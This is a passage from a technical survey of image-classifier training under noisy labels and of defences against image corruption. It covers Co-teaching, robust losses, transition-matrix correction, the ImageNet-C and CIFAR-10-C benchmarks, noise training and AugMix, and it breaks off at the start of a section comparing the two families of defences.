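Early-learning regularisation (ELR) keeps a network close to the predictions it made early in training. The agreement cascade trains three classifiers at the same time. The first learns from every example, and the second and third learn only from examples whose recorded label matches the previous classifier's current prediction. ELR beat the cascade under symmetric noise but lost to it under asymmetric noise, and both differences were statistically significant.

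Co-teaching went from five points above the undefended classifier to more than 18 below it. Under asymmetric noise it recognised no images from three rare classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Its ordinary accuracy was still 68.1%, which would have hidden the problem. Li and Wang's explanation is that rare classes start with high losses, which label flips to similar classes raise further. Co-teaching then discards those examples, so the networks never learn the classes and the losses stay high. Li and Wang didn't try Gui and colleagues' class-by-class ranking, which seems designed for this case.

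The collapse and the reversal both appeared only on the dataset with very unequal classes, so they don't establish a general rule about asymmetric noise. On a more balanced set of blood-cell images, Co-teaching scored 94.1% under 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 82.3% for the undefended classifier. ELR was the best method there under both kinds of noise, so the ranking didn't reverse.

Li and Wang also conclude that low loss "fundamentally fails" as a signal with frozen models, because the loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. In their own comparison, however, low loss selected correct labels more reliably than agreement did. When both methods selected the same number of skin images at 40% noise, 95.2% of the low-loss images had correct labels under symmetric noise, against 82.2% of those selected by agreement. Under asymmetric noise the figures were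 82.2% and 79.2%, so the lead of low loss shrank from 13 percentage points to 3. Low loss fails more completely when degraded images cause the wrong labels, since those images are hard to fit whatever their labels.

### Losses that symmetric noise cannot mislead

A robust loss avoids selection. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that some losses have the same best classifier with and without symmetric noise.

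Let L(p, k) be the loss when the network predicts the probabilities p and the label is k. Suppose that, for every possible prediction, the losses over all K labels add up to the same constant:

L(p, 1) + L(p, 2) + … + L(p, K) = C.

Let R be the clean risk, the average loss a classifier would have on correct labels. With symmetric noise at rate r, a label is correct with probability 1 − r, and each wrong class appears with probability r/(K − 1). The losses on the wrong classes add up to C minus the loss on the correct one. The noisy risk is therefore

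(1 − r) · R + r/(K − 1) · (C − R) = (1 − rK/(K − 1)) · R + rC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every classifier. As long as r is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of R is positive, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. For symmetric noise with ten classes, this limit is 90%. Above it, the factor is negative, and training would favour the classifier with the highest clean risk.

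Mean absolute error (MAE) satisfies the condition. For a recorded label y it equals 2 − 2p(y), and because the probabilities sum to one, the total over ten labels is always 18. With r = 0.4, the noisy risk is the clean risk multiplied by 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.556, plus a constant 0.4 × 18/9 = 0.8. A classifier that is always certain of the right class has a clean risk of 0 and a noisy risk of 0.8. One that is always certain of a wrong class has a clean risk of 2 and a noisy risk of 1.91. The noise narrows the gap between the two risks, but the first classifier still has the lower one.

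Cross-entropy fails the condition because its total over all labels depends on the network's prediction. With ten classes, the total is 23.0 if the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, and 41.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Under symmetric noise, a share of this total enters the risk and penalises confidence. With unlimited data, the penalty would not change the predicted class of a clear image. In practice, a robust loss helps more by limiting how strongly each wrong label influences the network.

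Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of label and prediction in the cross-entropy formula. It multiplies each predicted probability by the logarithm of the label's value, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, implementations replace it with a negative constant A. The loss then simplifies to −A(1 − p(y)), which equals MAE multiplied by −A/2. *NLKI* (2025), a paper on answering questions about images, uses the same form. The loss summed over all labels is always −A(K − 1), or 36 for ten classes if A = −4, so it meets the condition. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* adds reverse cross-entropy to ordinary cross-entropy, with a separate weight on each, because reverse cross-entropy tolerates noise but models learn faster with cross-entropy. The combined loss no longer meets the condition exactly.

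The α-loss connects the two extremes with one parameter:

α/(α − 1) · (1 − p(y)^((α − 1)/α)).

α-loss becomes cross-entropy as α approaches 1, and it becomes 1 − p(y), which is half of MAE, as α grows without limit. For α above 1, it is the same function as generalised cross-entropy, a widely used robust loss, with a different parameter. Its sum over all labels is constant only in the limit of infinite α. With α = 2 and ten classes, the sum ranges from 13.7 to 18.

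The parameter controls how strongly an unlikely label influences training. The table gives the size of the gradient on the recorded class's score for two copies of a clear horse photograph. The network assigns "horse" a probability of 0.90 and "deer" 0.02.

| Loss | Wrongly labelled "deer" | Correctly labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (α → 1) | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| α = 2 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
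| 1 − p(y) (α → ∞) | 0.02 | 0.09 |

In the infinite limit, the mislabelled copy pulls about a fifth as hard as the correct one, instead of ten times as hard. But the loss also reduces the influence of correct labels on unusual pictures, because it can't distinguish them from wrong labels. Training is also slow because the network gives every label a low probability at the start, which Ghosh and colleagues name as the main drawback of MAE.

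In their experiments on CIFAR-10, MAE matched cross-entropy at 78.1% accuracy without noise. With 60% symmetric noise, cross-entropy fell to 30.8% and MAE to 53.3%, so MAE was far from immune. The theorem concerns the best classifier for the expected loss, which a network trained on 50,000 examples may not find. On MNIST, which is easier, MAE still reached 98.0% with the same noise.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for converting other losses, including generalised cross-entropy, so that they meet the condition.

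### What pairflip noise requires

The derivation assumes that every wrong class is equally likely, so it weights the losses on all wrong labels equally. Pairflip noise violates this assumption. Ghosh and colleagues prove a similar result for flips that depend on the true class, under three further conditions. In every class, the correct label must be more common than any single wrong one, which is true of 45% pairflip. The loss on any one label may not exceed C/(K − 1), which holds for MAE. Finally, some network must reach zero loss on clean data.

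Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-loss condition restrictive, and it can fail on ambiguous images. Under 45% pairflip, the most common recorded label for a blurry animal can be "dog" even if the animal is probably a deer. Minimising MAE puts all the weight on the most common recorded label, so the network learns "dog". *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) proposes a broader family of losses with the same property. Such losses remove the influence of wrong labels when the correct label is the most common, but they can't recover the correct class when another label is more common.

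Measured results follow the theory fairly closely. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) compares many losses on CIFAR-10, taking the older losses' scores from an earlier paper. With 20% symmetric noise, cross-entropy scored 75.5% and generalised cross-entropy 86.9%. With 40% asymmetric noise from the fixed list, which normally means 20% of all labels are wrong, cross-entropy scored 75.3% and generalised cross-entropy 74.0%. So with about the same number of wrong labels, generalised cross-entropy gained 11 points over cross-entropy when the errors were spread out, but gained nothing when they were concentrated.

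ANTIDOTE, Birrell and Ebrahimi's own method, scored 84.6% in the asymmetric test, five points above the best of the other losses. It gives each example a weight that shrinks as the example's loss rises relative to the rest of the batch. It therefore relies mainly on the small-loss assumption, although it runs like a modified loss.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Loss correction uses the pattern of errors instead of trying to withstand it. If the transition matrix T is known, the network's class probabilities can be converted into predictions about the recorded label, and training compares those with the label. The loss becomes

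−log Σ p(i) · T(ỹ | i), summed over the true classes i,

where ỹ is the recorded label. Under 45% pairflip, a network that is certain a picture shows a horse assigns the label "ship" a probability of 0.45. Seeing "ship" on 45% of horses is then exactly what it predicts, and it has no reason to change its answer. With the right matrix, this works for concentrated errors as well as scattered ones, and even for flip rates above 50%. The assumption is that errors depend only on the class, so that one matrix describes every image.

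In practice the matrix is usually unknown. Han and colleagues tested a version that trains an ordinary network on the noisy labels, estimates the matrix from its predictions, and then trains again using that estimate. On CIFAR-10 it scored 84.6% with 20% symmetric noise, two points above Co-teaching, but 6.6% with 45% pairflip noise, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. The corrected network had learned systematically wrong answers because the initial network had memorised the noise, which made the estimated matrix misleading. The method does help under milder conditions: Li and colleagues found that with 40% asymmetric noise it raised accuracy, measured over the last ten epochs, from 72.3% to 83.1%.

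Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested two newer ways of estimating the noise transition matrix on nine classes of tissue images. With 50% image-dependent label noise, the two methods ended training at 53.1% and 54.0%, below the 56.5% of the undefended network. Both methods assume that noise depends only on the class, which was false in that test, but this can't fully explain the results. With 50% symmetric noise, where the assumption holds, they ended at 52.4% and 56.9%, against 52.3% with no defence. Correcting the expected loss evidently did not stop the networks from memorising individual examples.

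### How far the scores have moved

The Co-teaching figures from 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (Han, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results on the same three CIFAR-10 tests. Its method replaces Co-teaching's networks with small transformers and also learns from the discarded images without using their labels.

| Method | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 45% pairflip |
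|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2018) | 76.3% | 48.9% | 49.5% |
| Co-teaching (2018) | 82.3% | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Contrastive Co-Transformer (2025) | 86.0% | 80.1% | 74.9% |

Over seven years, scores rose six points under 50% symmetric noise but only two under pairflip. The best scores of 2025 are higher. DivideMix had already passed 94% at a stated 50% symmetric noise in 2020, though with a deeper network and the easier version of the noise, and Fan and Li's NegScale now exceeds 95% on all of its synthetic CIFAR-10 tests.

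Some of the gain from a defence also depends on when training stops. On the tissue images with 50% symmetric noise, Ma and colleagues' undefended network fell to 52.3% by the end of training, while Co-teaching held 82.8%. But when they picked the stopping point using a validation set that also had noisy labels, the undefended network scored 93.0%, ahead of DivideMix at 90.2% and Co-teaching at 87.7%. With 50% image-dependent noise, the same procedure gave 76.3% without a defence, 89.6% with Co-teaching and 90.4% with the combination of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy, so these defences added 13 or 14 points to what early stopping achieved alone.

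### Defences that leave the image alone

Co-teaching, robust losses and loss correction change which labels are used in training, how much influence each one has, or which true class it is treated as probably representing. In each case, the loss depends only on the network's predictions for the unmodified training images. Two networks that make the same predictions on clear images of horses therefore have the same loss on those images, even if one of them classifies a foggy horse as a ship. These methods don't explicitly train the network to keep its predictions stable when an image changes, so any robustness to fog or blur would be a side effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a different kind of method because it changes how the optimiser updates the weights.

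DivideMix is a partial exception. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network towards the same target for both. For unlabelled images it also penalises the gap between prediction and target, which amounts to a consistency loss. Without the altered copies, its best accuracy under 40% asymmetric noise fell from 93.4% to 89.5%. Li and colleagues set the weight of the unlabelled penalty to zero for that test, for 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and for two large collections of web images with real label errors, so in those cases only the shared targets encourage stable predictions. The copies serve mainly to produce more reliable labels, and Li and colleagues did not test the trained networks on corrupted images.

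The Contrastive Co-Transformer also includes a term that rewards agreement, but the agreement is between its two networks' internal representations of the same image. Both networks receive the image unaltered, so they can agree perfectly on a clear image of a horse and still both fail when that image is blurred.

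## ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and the defences built for them

Defences against input corruption change the training images, or sometimes the network, and usually assume that every label is correct. Researchers compare them on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. The meaning of a good score depends on how the test images were made, what training data is allowed, and how a network's errors are combined into one number.

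### Seventy-five ways to damage a photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups. Each type has five severities, giving 75 combinations. ImageNet-C applies all 75 to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which makes 3.75 million test images, and CIFAR-10-C applies them to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one more type to each group for tuning.

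| Group | Test types | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. The program adds a separate random number to every colour value of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and clips the result to that scale. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the severity sets its standard deviation. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) lists the five standard deviations for ImageNet-C as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. At severity 1, a mid-grey value of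 0.5 nearly always stays between 0.34 and 0.66. At severity 5, about 19% of such values are clipped to 0 or 1.

The fog corruption uses the diamond-square algorithm, a computer-graphics method for drawing clouds and landscapes. The algorithm starts with random values on a coarse grid, then sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset. It repeats this on finer grids with smaller offsets, which produces cloudy patches of many sizes. The program adds the pattern to the photograph and rescales the result, which lowers the contrast. Each image gets a different pattern. The pattern does not depend on distance, whereas real fog hides far objects more than near ones.

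Pixelation is simpler: the program shrinks the picture and enlarges it again.

ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage, which can affect scores. Rusak and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which networks did worse on the stored files than on the same corruptions applied in memory. They still use the stored files, as Hendrycks and Dietterich advise, so that others can reproduce their results.

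ImageNet-C gives each corrupted picture its original label, but at severity 5, the highest level, the picture sometimes no longer shows that class. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. A standard ImageNet-C score weights all five severities equally, so part of the measured error comes from pictures that perhaps nobody could classify.

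### What a network may train on

Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on any clean dataset, with ordinary cropping and mirroring and with distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. They ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruption types, and to say so if they do. The four extra types let researchers choose settings without using the test corruptions.

Two papers can therefore report "robustness on ImageNet-C corruptions" and mean different things. *BIRD* (2025), which studies how to pass robustness from a teacher network to a student, trains the teachers on the 15 test types and tests the students on the four extra types, reversing the usual roles. This is a reasonable way to measure generalisation, but the results are not comparable with standard scores.

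### Why 76.7 is not an error rate

For a network f and a corruption type c, let E(f, s, c) be the share of images that f gets wrong at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)],

usually given as a percentage. AlexNet is a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors.

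The table gives each network's error on three corruption types, averaged over the five severities. The ResNet-50 errors are calculated from its published corruption errors, which Hendrycks and Dietterich round to whole numbers.

| Type | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57 |
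| Average | 75.7% | 52% | 68 |

On these three corruption types, ResNet-50 makes 68% as many errors as AlexNet, on average, but it gets 52% of the images wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's error by AlexNet's because some types are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object's class more often than a brightness change does. As a result, one percentage point of error counts about 1.6 times as much on brightness, where AlexNet's error is lowest, as on impulse noise, where it is highest.

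ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 over all 15 corruption types, but its actual error, calculated from the corruption errors, is about 61%. This agrees with the 39.2% accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured directly for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. mCE is easy to confuse with an error rate. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes its mCE values as "error rates" in the caption of a table where the plain ResNet-50 has 76.7. That would mean an accuracy of 23.3%, but another table in the paper gives the baseline accuracy as 39.2%. An mCE can also exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, scores 104.4, which means it makes slightly more errors than AlexNet.

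On CIFAR-10-C, most researchers compute mCE by averaging the errors over corruption types and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's errors as on ImageNet-C. An mCE of 11.2 computed this way means that the network misclassifies 11.2% of the images, so mCEs on the two benchmarks are in different units.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so that it measures how much accuracy a network loses to corruption. AlexNet's error rises by about 35 points, from 43.5% on clean images to 79% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's by about 37, from 23.9% to 61%. ResNet-50's relative mCE is therefore 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Several years of better networks had improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images but, by this measure, had hardly reduced the loss from corruption.

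An mCE also depends on how the researchers trained their baseline. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in the 2019 benchmark paper but 80.6 in the paper that introduced the defence AugMix, although its clean error is 23.9% in both. This 3.9-point difference is about as large as the gains some papers report for a new method, so only comparisons within one training set-up are safe.

### Practice on one distortion, tested on another

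The obvious defence is to train on corrupted images. For some time it was unclear whether this prepares a network for other kinds of corruption, because two careful experiments suggested opposite answers.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks similar to ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet pictures grouped into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each of their first networks on one kind of distortion and compared it with people who classified distorted pictures in a laboratory, with each picture shown for 200 milliseconds. Each network was far more accurate than the people on the distortion it had been trained on, so the architecture could handle every distortion in the test.

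Training on one distortion mostly did not make networks robust to others. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount, drawn evenly from a fixed range, to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 classes) on the other. For some other pairs of distortions, training on one slightly improved accuracy on the other, and for others it reduced accuracy.

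Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of image at once, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. These networks did well on the kinds they were trained on but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. So training on varied images did not make networks robust to unseen noise either, at least with this set of distortions.

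Rusak and colleagues got a much better result from plain Gaussian noise. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images were clean and half had noise added. Of the nine standard deviations they tried, about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than any noise in ImageNet-C. At that setting, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

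Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test types, so this breaks the benchmark's rule, and Rusak and colleagues mark such scores with brackets. To address this, they also trained a network on speckle noise, one of the four extra types, and it reached 46.4%. They then scored every network on the 12 types outside the noise group. The middle column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Extra training images | All 15 types | Three noise types | Other 12 types |
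|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Stylised images | 45.2% | 40% | 46.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 59% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 50.4% | 64% | 47.0% |
| Learned noise and stylised images | 52.6% | 61% | 50.6% |

Stylised images are photographs repainted in the style of an artwork, which replaces their textures but keeps their shapes. The learned noise comes from a small second network, trained to produce the noise that most increases the classifier's loss. Training alternates between this network and the classifier, which learns from images with the noise added. In the version shown here, the second network can produce noise in small clumps as well as in independent pixels.

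Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 32 points on the three noise types and by almost five on the other 12 corruption types. The gain on blur, weather and digital damage was larger than most researchers had expected, but the three noise types account for about three fifths of the overall improvement. Other methods remained better on some types, such as motion and zoom blur.

Rusak and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier experiment mainly to noise strength, since Geirhos and colleagues used far heavier noise. Geirhos and colleagues also trained from scratch, and most of their networks saw only distorted images, whereas Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean and began with a network that already recognised clear photographs. The tests differed too. ImageNet-C includes mild severities, on which a slightly more robust network can correctly classify many more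 images, while a partial gain would not show in near-chance accuracy on heavy noise. Training on one distortion can therefore help with others, but how much depends on the distortion's strength, which researchers have to tune. Rusak and colleagues found that drawing the noise strength from several values gave worse results on the non-noise corruptions than using the single best value.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried two other remedies that did not work. Denoising the pictures with a standard method before classification raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because it also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise. Stability training, which adds a penalty when the network's prediction for a slightly noisy picture differs from its prediction for the clean one, gave a worse mCE than no defence at every setting they tried. The noise they used in this training was uniform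 with a maximum of at most 0.1. If that is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, its standard deviation was below 0.06, about a tenth of what Rusak and colleagues later found best. The weak noise may explain the failure, but so may the short training, which lasted only five further epochs.

### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes many mild, varied alterations of each training picture using ordinary image operations. These include rotating, shifting and shearing the picture, reducing its number of colour levels (posterising) and inverting its bright pixels (solarising). The method uses no noise or blur and, to follow the benchmark's rule, leaves out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. Some overlap with the benchmark remains, since Rusak and colleagues point out that a posterised picture looks rather like one with JPEG damage.

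For each training picture, AugMix proceeds as follows:

1. It draws three random operations for each of three chains, and uses the first one, the first two or all three in sequence.
2. It draws three random weights that add up to one, and averages the outputs of the three chains with those weights.
3. It draws a number m between 0 and 1, and blends m parts of the original picture with 1 − m parts of the average.

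If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m is 0.4, the original horse image makes up 40% of the result, and the three altered versions make up 30%, 18% and 12%.

A long sequence of operations can produce an image that no longer resembles the original, but blending the original back in keeps the picture recognisable. Blending also protects the label. Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour-swapping operation that makes a picture of one kind of bird look like another kind. Training on such a picture with its old label adds label noise to a clean dataset.

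AugMix makes two altered versions of each picture and trains the network with the loss

−log p₀(y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂).

Here p₀ is the network's prediction for the original picture, p₁ and p₂ are its predictions for the two altered versions, y is the recorded label, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is a consistency loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the three predictions,

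JS(p₀, p₁, p₂) = ⅓ · [KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)],

where KL(p ‖ M) is the sum of p(k) · log(p(k)/M(k)) over the classes k. It measures how far one prediction lies from the average, and it is zero when they agree.

Suppose the network gives a horse photograph probabilities of 0.9 for horse and 0.1 for deer. It gives the first altered version the same probabilities, but gives the second 0.3 for horse and 0.7 for deer. The average prediction is 0.7 for horse and 0.3 for deer. The KL divergences of the three predictions from this average are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.34, and their mean, the consistency loss, is about 0.19. Training lowers this loss by making the three predictions more alike. For three predictions, the loss can't exceed log 3, or about 1.1, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

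### What the consistency loss ignores

The Jensen-Shannon term does not use the label y, as Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) state in *NoisyMix*, a method that builds on AugMix. If an annotator had labelled the horse a deer, the consistency loss in the example would still be 0.19. But the cross-entropy term would rise from 0.1 to 2.3, and its gradient would push the network towards "deer" as it does without AugMix.

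The consistency loss also doesn't favour the right answer over a wrong one. If the network predicts "deer" with certainty for all three versions of the mislabelled horse, both terms fall to zero. The consistency loss may still make memorisation harder, because the total loss reaches zero only if the network gives the wrong answer on a stream of altered pictures as well as on the original. Otstot and colleagues tested directly whether that is enough when many labels are wrong.

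*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) is a variant of AugMix that makes heavier use of the labels. Instead of choosing the blending weights at random, it searches for the mixture on which the network's loss against the recorded label is highest. Wang, Xiao and colleagues report gains over the previous best methods of 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.5 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.7 on ImageNet-C, with about 1.5 times AugMix's training time on ImageNet. They did not design it for wrong labels. If a horse were mislabelled as a deer, the search would look for the blend that the network finds least like a deer, and training would then teach the network to classify that blend as a deer.

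The consistency loss contributes less to AugMix than its prominence in the method suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of AugMix in turn and measured the error of a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
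| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains, consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

AugMix lowers error on CIFAR-10-C by 15.7 points, and 13.8 of those come from its augmented images alone. Its consistency loss accounts for the other 1.9, and for 3.9 of the 17.4 points removed on CIFAR-100-C. This fits the failure of stability training, which had a consistency penalty but applied it to only one weak kind of noise. If AugMix helps a network trained on wrong labels, the consistency loss, which doesn't use labels, isn't necessarily the reason.

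AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. When Hendrycks and colleagues added stylised images, mCE fell further, to 64.9. Rusak and colleagues tested the released AugMix network and measured 48.3% accuracy over all 15 corruption types and 50.4% on the 12 types outside the noise group, three points higher than Gaussian noise training on those 12. The AugMix network classified about 40% of the noisy images correctly, against 27% for the plain network, although it had never trained on noise.

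### Small images in 2025

On CIFAR, the best recent results come from training on more kinds of altered images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) add synthetic images generated by a diffusion model, repaint some of the real and synthetic images in the style of paintings, and apply TrivialAugment, which makes one randomly chosen alteration to an image. In some runs they also erase random patches or add kinds of noise absent from the test sets.

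Siedel and colleagues compared many defences on one type of network. The scores are accuracies, so higher is better. The last column shows accuracy on CIFAR-100-C̄, a second set of corruptions that other researchers later chose to be unlike those in the original benchmark.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Synthetic images only added | 72.8% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
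| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
| NoisyMix | 92.4% | 72.4% | not reported |
| Synthetic, stylised, TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 92.4% | 72.9% | 62.7% |

Mixup and CutMix both combine two pictures and their labels. Mixup averages the pictures, while CutMix pastes a patch of one into the other. NoisyMix combines AugMix with Mixup and adds noise to both the pictures and the network's hidden layers. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for most methods but took the NoisyMix result from a separate rerun, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

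When trained twice as long, for 600 epochs, their best combinations reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, against 92.8% and 72.8% for NoisyMix, also after 600 epochs. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 was 97.0%, so corruption lowered it by 3.5 points on average. With standard training, the table shows a drop of 23 points from a clean accuracy of 94.6%.

The last column is a reason for caution. The two sets of corruptions are about equally hard for a network with no defence, at 48.1% and 46.7%, but the best method in the table gains 25 points on the original set and only 16 on the second. AugMix is ten points ahead of Mixup and CutMix on the original set and level with them on the second. Some of the progress since 2019 is therefore limited to corruptions that resemble the 15 familiar types, even when researchers follow the rule against training on them. Years of published scores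 on one benchmark have probably influenced which alterations researchers choose.

Methods that only mix pairs of images remain far behind on corrupted images. *S²-FracMix* (2026) proposes a mixing scheme that reaches 53.8% on CIFAR-100-C with a ResNet-18, compared with 51.4% for AdAutoMix, the best of the earlier schemes it tests, and 46.7% for CutMix. The same network scores 82.7% on clean images, close to the best in Siedel and colleagues' experiments, so two networks can have nearly the same clean accuracy and differ by about 20 points on corrupted images.

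### ImageNet-C in 2026

In the newest ImageNet-C result, Yang and colleagues observed that some filters give nearly the same output for a clean image and its corrupted version, while others change a great deal. When they kept only the more stable half of the filters in the first stage of a trained ResNet-18, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was narrower than when they kept the other half.

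Their method, Suppress and Diversify, applies this during training. In the early epochs, it compares the outputs of the first-stage filters on clean and corrupted images. It keeps the half whose outputs change least and replaces the rest with altered copies of them, made by shuffling the weights between channels and flipping or transposing them. Training then continues as normal. The extra computation lengthens each epoch in which it runs by about 0.01%.

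| Network | mCE without | mCE with | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | 76.2% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 | 61.5 | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 | 50.7 | 84.0% | 82.9% |

Each network's mCE fell by three to five points, while its clean accuracy fell by just over one point. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which AugMix had avoided. They can recover most of the lost accuracy by combining networks for clean images. In a separate comparison, the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, or to 46.3% with strong augmentation. DAMP, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the images during training, reached 41.4%.

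These gains are small next to those from a better starting network. The modern training recipe (stronger augmentation and better optimisation) lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 66.5, and switching to ConvNeXt-base, a 2022 convolutional network, lowered it to 53.6. An mCE of 50.7 corresponds to an error of about 40% on corrupted images, compared with 17% on clean ones. Progress on ResNet-50 has been slower than the number of new methods would suggest. The ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues trained in 2020 with learned noise and stylised images has an accuracy of 52.6% on corrupted images, above the 46.3% that Yang and colleagues report in their comparison six years later.

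The set-up can affect these comparisons considerably. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 12.2 points in its original paper. In the table above, the gap between the plain and AugMix networks is 3.9 points, although both papers use the same architecture and benchmark.

Pre-training on a large image dataset also helps a great deal. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a pre-trained model can give substantially more robustness than training one from scratch. Siedel and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, are consistent with this. Without any special defence, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet reached 54.6% accuracy on the corrupted version, more than double the 24.7% of a network trained from scratch. Their best defence raised the transformer to 62.0%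 and a network trained from scratch to about 50%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pre-training, because Tiny ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet and the transformer had already learned them.

### The labels behind the alterations

All the training methods described here, apart from the consistency loss, depend on the recorded labels. Noise training, stylised images and TrivialAugment alter a picture but keep its label, so if the label is wrong, the network gets many varied pictures with the same wrong label. AugMix compares the label only with the prediction for the original picture, and its consistency loss pulls the predictions for the altered versions towards the same answer, right or wrong. Synthetic images take their labels from the class the generator was asked to draw, so the accuracy of those labels depends on the generator.

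In the newest recipes, even the consistency loss can be unnecessary. Siedel and colleagues added it to their combination of synthetic images, stylisation and TrivialAugment, which tripled the number of training images. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on the corrupted Tiny ImageNet, so they left the loss out. Every part of the training loss for their best CIFAR networks therefore uses a label, for real and synthetic images alike.

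## Crossing the two tests: robust losses and AugMix on CIFAR

AugMix's consistency loss compares different versions of an image without using labels, and a robust loss makes no such comparison. Still, AugMix might help with wrong labels as a side effect, and a robust loss might help with corrupted images. Otstot and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training networks on images with wrong labels and measuring their errors on corrupted images with correct labels.

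### Eight ways to train

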